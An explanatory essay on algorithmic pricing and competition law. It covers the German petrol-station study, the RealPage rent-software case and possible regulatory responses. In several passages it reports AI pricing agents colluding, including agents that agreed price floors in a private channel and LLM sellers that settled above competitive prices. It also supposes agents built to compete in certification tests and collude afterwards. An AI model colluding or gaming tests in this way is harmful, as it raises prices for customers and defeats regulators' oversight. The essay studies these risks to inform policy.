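Bichler and colleagues suggest that online marketplaces limit what sellers know about each other by giving pricing agents delayed or summarised data instead of a full history of rivals' prices, though they don't claim that this would guarantee competition. It could make quick retaliation harder, but it wouldn't have stopped Anthropic's agents from reading the public listings board. Customers need current prices to find the cheapest seller, and an agent can read the same page.

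## Petrol prices, rents and the law on pricing software

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to find out which sellers use pricing software, let alone what messages their agents exchange. German petrol stations are easier to study than most because their prices are public. Since August 2013, every station has had to report each price change in real time to a government unit, which passes it on to websites, phone apps and satellite navigation systems. The aim was to help drivers find cheap fuel, but the data also lets a station's software track rivals' prices.

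### Finding the stations that used software

AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, describe its method in a summary with the same title. The researchers tracked how often each station changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to changes in oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to changes in the local weather. They then used a statistical test to find the week when each measure changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other.

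A station counts as an adopter of pricing software if, for example, it doubles its number of daily price changes in June 2017 and starts responding to rivals within minutes two weeks later. More frequent price changes alone are not enough. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which is consistent with when vendors began promoting the software. The number of adopters is only a rough estimate, because a new manager could produce the same pattern, and Assad, Clark and colleagues' 2021 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* put the share at about 30% using three measures instead of four.

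Stations that buy software may also differ from those that don't. A good manager might both adopt it and earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a decision at headquarters shouldn't depend on one station's manager. This works only if the brand didn't change anything else about its pricing at the same time. As a check, the 2021 draft instead predicted adoption from the quality of local broadband, which gave similar but somewhat larger results.

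### What happened to margins

A station's margin is the difference between its retail price and the wholesale cost of the fuel. Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but the average hides the most important result. The 2021 draft treats each postcode as a market and gives these figures:

| Stations in the market | Stations that adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
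| One | One | No significant change |
| Two | One | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

Where both stations adopted, the average price rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. The published version adds markets with three stations, where margins also rose only if all three adopted. Clark and Ershov put the increase in margins in these two- and three-station markets at almost 40%, while MSI (2024), describing a later talk by Ershov, puts it at 30%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern is the same in every version.

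The pattern matters because software could raise margins without weakening competition, for example by predicting when drivers will pay more. Stations with no local rival would also benefit from better predictions, but their average margins didn't change significantly. Their highest prices fell, so the software may have helped some of their customers.

### A year's delay

In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets didn't begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. Each station also became more likely to answer its rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to answer an increase. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

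Undercutting is much less attractive when rivals respond quickly. Suppose two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €50 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 800 litres an hour until the other notices, earning €64 an hour, €14 more than before. Once the rival matches the cut, each sells 500 litres an hour again and earns €40, €10 less than at the start. If the rival takes five hours to respond, the first station gains €70, which it loses after seven hours at the matched price. If the rival takes five minutes, the gain is about €1.17 and is lost after seven minutes.

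Assad and colleagues interpret the delay and the matching as signs that the software learned to collude tacitly. This is plausible, but the evidence for the matching is weaker than it looks, because they identified adopters by how quickly stations responded. Adopters would therefore be expected to respond quickly. The difference between cuts and increases is more informative, since the method didn't require it.

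The stations' software must also have learned differently from the Q-learning programs in the laboratory, which needed hundreds of thousands of periods, because even a station that changed its price 20 times a day would make only 7,300 changes in a year. Commercial software starts from historical data, which would save time, but some of the delay could have come from staff adjusting its settings or slowly learning to trust it.

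The matching could also have arisen without collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even when every firm is competing. A firm has less reason to cut its price if it knows its rival will automatically follow, and neither firm needs to have learned a punishment strategy. However, this doesn't obviously explain why margins took a year to rise.

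It is also unclear whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, the supplier might have used information from both to link their prices. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software that stations use, which would help separate the effect of sharing a supplier from the effect of having two algorithms in one market. They also say they know of no direct evidence that any of the software firms or petrol brands broke the law.

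### How RealPage recommended rents

The main American case concerns RealPage, a Texas company that openly supplied competing landlords with software that recommends rents. In August 2024, the US government and several states sued it, and in January 2025 they added six companies that manage flats as defendants. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the government's case and its settlement with RealPage.

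Two of RealPage's products, AIRM and YieldStar, used landlords' private data to recommend rents to competing landlords. The data included rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The software collected much of it automatically from landlords' building management systems.

Private data matters because an advertised rent can differ from what the tenant pays. If a landlord advertises a flat at $2,000 a month but offers one month free, the tenant pays an average of about $1,833 a month over a year. A rival that sees only the advertisement may not respond to the discount, so the landlord can use it to win tenants. Pricing software that has the lease terms can account for the discount when it recommends a rent to the rival, so the landlord has less to gain from offering one.

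The government also objected to how the software used the data. The software calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' rents, but allegedly treated only the floor as a strict limit. Suppose the range is $1,800 to $2,200, and the software's other calculations suggest $1,700 for one flat and $2,300 for another. It would raise the first figure to $1,800 but could leave the second at $2,300, so the average recommended rent would rise from $2,000 to $2,050. If other landlords' software then includes those rents in its calculations, their ranges may rise too.

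The government claimed that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage, that they had agreed with RealPage to use software that aligned their prices, and that RealPage had used its data to monopolise the market for such software. The first two claims didn't require proof that landlords had met and fixed a rent, because each landlord had a contract with RealPage. The government also alleged that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage held for its users, which would look much more like an ordinary cartel.

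### What the settlements changed

RealPage settled in November 2025 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

The settlement distinguishes between training a model and using it to price a particular flat. When the software prices a flat, it can use public data and the owner's private data, but not a competitor's private data. The exception is that owners without two years of suitable records can use data from a building in a different metropolitan area. For training, RealPage can use other landlords' private data only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a current lease. It can't use rents except in a model that predicts whether tenants will accept a renewal offer.

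The software can exceed the ceiling only if it can also go below the floor by the same percentage, which each landlord chooses. RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or hold discussions about pricing strategies at its meetings. A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the company's code. The settlement lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four.

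The Department of Justice considers this enough to restore competition between landlords. Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reports that a group favouring stronger enforcement disagreed. The software can still follow advertised rents, and German petrol margins rose in a market where rivals' prices were public, so a ban on sharing private data may not be enough. But advertised rents are less informative than petrol prices because flats differ and discounts can be hidden, so the ban probably makes more difference to rents than it would to petrol.

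Several landlords have also settled. A judge approved the government's deal with Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

A proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 homes, goes further than RealPage's in some respects. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), it would bar the company from agreeing with a competitor to use a particular pricing product, and from using outside software trained on data from beyond its own properties. Taken literally, the second restriction would rule out models that RealPage may still sell to others, unless RealPage trained a separate version for Willow Bridge.

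The government's settlement with RealPage doesn't compensate tenants. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 private lawsuits against the company in 2022 and 2023. In the United States, people harmed by a breach of competition law can claim three times their losses, but those suing RealPage can't use this settlement as proof and must show for themselves that the company broke the law.

### Why cartel law looks for an agreement

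Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but do not reach a full agreement. Tacit collusion normally falls outside both laws.

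This gap is partly deliberate. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and one raises its price from €1.70 to €1.75. If the other follows, it may be colluding tacitly, or its fuel may also have become more expensive. A court that banned it from following would have to tell it what to charge instead. Lawyers call such behaviour "conscious parallelism", and ICLE, a think tank that favours restraint in regulating pricing software, emphasises that it differs from an actual agreement.

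Clark and Ershov add that outsiders can't see the rule people follow when setting prices, so authorities look for communication instead. Software is different in principle because its rule is in the code. A Q-learning program's rule is in its table of scores, but a language model's prompt may contain only an instruction to maximise profit. To discover the model's rule, an investigator would have to run an undercutting test like Tran and Yu's.

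### Applying the law to three kinds of agents

If agents exchange messages, there may be an ordinary agreement. Anthropic's agents settled on price floors in a private channel, which would be illegal price-fixing if employees of competing firms had done it. A firm might reply that it never told its agent to collude and knew nothing about the messages. Ghaemi, in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, a survey of the field, argues that this is a serious problem for laws based on human intent and agreement.

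Accepting this defence in full would be a mistake. The firm chose the agent, gave it a goal and kept the profits, and excusing ignorance would reward firms for not reading their agents' messages. But ignorance could reasonably affect the punishment. A small shop that bought an ordinary sales agent might have to give back what it gained, while a firm whose managers saw the messages and let the agent continue would face harsher penalties.

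Competition law is much harder to apply to agents that only watch prices. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm's own decision to adopt pricing software wouldn't break competition law in most jurisdictions, even if prices rise as a result. In Tran and Yu's experiment, two pairs of trained models charged $2, but only one pair punished price cuts. Current law would probably treat the pairs alike, because neither made an agreement. That would change if the operators had agreed in advance to use agents that punish cuts, because people would then have made an agreement.

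Rivals that buy one model from one developer fall somewhere between these cases. Sharing a supplier does not by itself show collusion, just as two shops do not collude by buying electricity from the same company. Competitors that coordinate through a common supplier or customer form what lawyers call a "hub-and-spoke" cartel, and a prosecutor would usually need evidence that they understood they were acting together. In RealPage's case, the government alleged that landlords supplied private data for use in setting one another's prices and knew that the software was likely to align those prices.

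Two shops that separately ask the same chatbot for a price have done neither of these things, even if they get the same answer. The case would be closer to RealPage's if a supplier built a pricing agent for one industry, trained it on its clients' sales and told them that their competitors used it too. Cao and Hu's theory, in which retraining on sellers' results pushes prices up, describes such a supplier better than a general chatbot. RealPage's settlement binds only RealPage, but it would largely prevent such a loop there, because a model that isn't trained on past rents can't learn which were most profitable.

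### Judging firms by their prices

The most direct reform would make firms liable for high prices whether or not they agreed on them. Ghaemi lists strict liability, which applies regardless of intent, among the options. Strict liability would cover tacit collusion and give every firm a reason to check what its agent was doing.

The main objection to strict liability is that a court would need to know the competitive price. The petrol study suggests one way to estimate it: compare markets where every station adopted the software with similar markets where none did. This stops working once all sellers have adopted the software, which is when the harm may be greatest. Strict liability could also punish a firm for its rival's behaviour, since a station's most profitable price depends on what the station across the road charges.

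Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested a narrower change in 2018. As Clark and Ershov describe it, a firm involved in prohibited conduct might have to prove that its algorithm did not contribute to it. The Commission also raised the possibility of making suppliers of pricing software liable, but proposed considering these changes only if more evidence of algorithmic collusion emerged.

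Shifting the burden of proof would encourage firms to keep good records, but it wouldn't help where the conduct is lawful, as tacit collusion usually is. Making suppliers liable seems more useful because one supplier may serve hundreds of sellers and is better able to test its product than they are. But a supplier could then be punished for instructions its customer wrote, so liability would have to depend on what the supplier designed or could reasonably have known.

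### Auditing prices for missed profits

A regulator could instead examine a seller's past prices for signs that it wasn't competing. One such test looks for punishment, such as a sharp price cut whenever a rival undercuts the seller, but it would miss some harmful cases. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can come close to the monopoly level even when the sellers' strategies contain no threats.

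Bichler and colleagues tested seven conventional learning programs in a market where customers buy only from the cheapest seller. Most pairs ended up close to the competitive price, but two copies of a program called UCB kept their prices 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits and doesn't use its rival's price.

Another test is whether the seller kept passing up profits. A competing firm should undercut its rivals when doing so would raise its profit, so a firm that repeatedly doesn't may be colluding. The details of the test matter a lot. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, have no costs, price in whole euros and share 100 customers equally when their prices match. Every fourth day both charge €10, and on the other days both charge €3. Each earns €500 on the €10 days and €150 on the €3 days, an average of €237.50 a day.

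A lenient audit tests whether the seller would have earned more by charging one fixed price throughout. The best fixed price is €9, which would win all 100 customers every fourth day and none on the other days, earning an average of €225 a day. The seller passes, although customers pay €4.75 on average for something that costs nothing to supply. A strict audit tests each price separately. On the days when the seller charged €10, it could have earned €900 instead of €500 by charging €9, so it fails.

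Theory supports the strict audit. Bichler and colleagues explain that when products are identical, two sellers that would both pass such a test end up with profits close to zero, whereas sellers that would pass only the lenient audit can keep prices high. But to run the strict audit, the regulator needs to know how many customers the seller would have won at other prices, which is much harder to estimate when products differ. The audit would also fail sellers that are simply bad at pricing, and many of the language models in Tran and Yu's tests seemed not to understand their market at all.

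For that reason, a failed audit should lead first to an investigation or an order to correct the software, not a fine. Customers benefit from the correction whether the cause was collusion or incompetence, and an incompetent seller would also earn more. Fines make more sense if the seller refuses to change.

### Testing agents before they set prices

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them. An algorithm that responded to every price cut with a price war, for instance, would fail the test. Testing could prevent harm that an audit would find only after it had happened.

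Regulators have begun to explore the method. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, by Neves and Bussmann of Brazil's competition authority, proposes using language models as simulated sellers. In their market, each unit costs 2 to make. The competitive price is 6, above cost because the two products differ, and a cartel would charge 8. Sellers running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, settled above the competitive price without being told to collude. The results also differed between English and Portuguese simulations, so a certificate based on English tests might not be reliable in Brazil.

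Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, found that a prompt's tone could matter too. Two Gemini agents chose how much of each of two products to make. They divided the products between them after two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but had only partly specialised after five rounds when it was about dominating the competitor. The experiment was too small to show that efficiency prompts are generally worse for competition, and dividing products doesn't always raise prices. But the result supports the proposal that firms disclose their prompts and test several versions before using an agent.

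Bichler and colleagues found that the software around the model also affects prices, so the number of possible tests grows quickly. With four models, ten prompts and two ways of connecting the model to the market, there are 80 kinds of seller, which can form 3,240 pairs and 88,560 groups of three. Any update to a model might also change the results.

Certification works better for things that are easier to check. Under Willow Bridge's proposed settlement, the company can avoid a monitor if the vendor of any outside software certifies that the product complies with the limits on competitors' data. An inspector can verify this from the data and code without predicting how the software will behave in every market. But the certificate does not rule out the software colluding by watching public prices.

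A sensible compromise would be to certify data sources for all widely used pricing products and reserve simulations for the riskiest ones, such as an agent used by most sellers in a small market. Passing a simulation shouldn't protect a firm from later investigation. Otherwise, suppliers could design agents that compete in the test and collude afterwards.

### Leaving the law alone

The case for restraint is that pricing software also has benefits and that the evidence of harm is still limited. ICLE argues that the effects depend on the market, the software's design and how firms use it, and points out that flexible prices can help firms use their capacity better. For example, software that lowers the price of an empty flat or hotel room sooner, so that it doesn't go unused, helps both the owner and the customer.

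The laboratory evidence is too fragile to justify a broad ban, since the results often change with the prompt, the rival or the number of prices available. Congress or the EU could easily end up banning a behaviour that disappears with the next generation of models.

But a fragile outcome can still be common. If one arrangement in ten produces high profits, firms that test several will tend to find it and keep it. Outside the laboratory, margins at the German stations rose by about a third where all the local competitors appear to have adopted the software. This evidence comes from a single study of one unusually transparent market, so it doesn't show that pricing software generally raises prices, but it does make complete inaction hard to defend.

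A cheap first step would be a confidential register of pricing software and its users. The software reached German stations in 2017, yet in a draft from January 2021 Assad and colleagues still had to guess which stations used it. With a register, they would have known this and which neighbouring stations shared a supplier. A register would be even more valuable in markets without a public record of every price, where a similar rise could easily go unnoticed.
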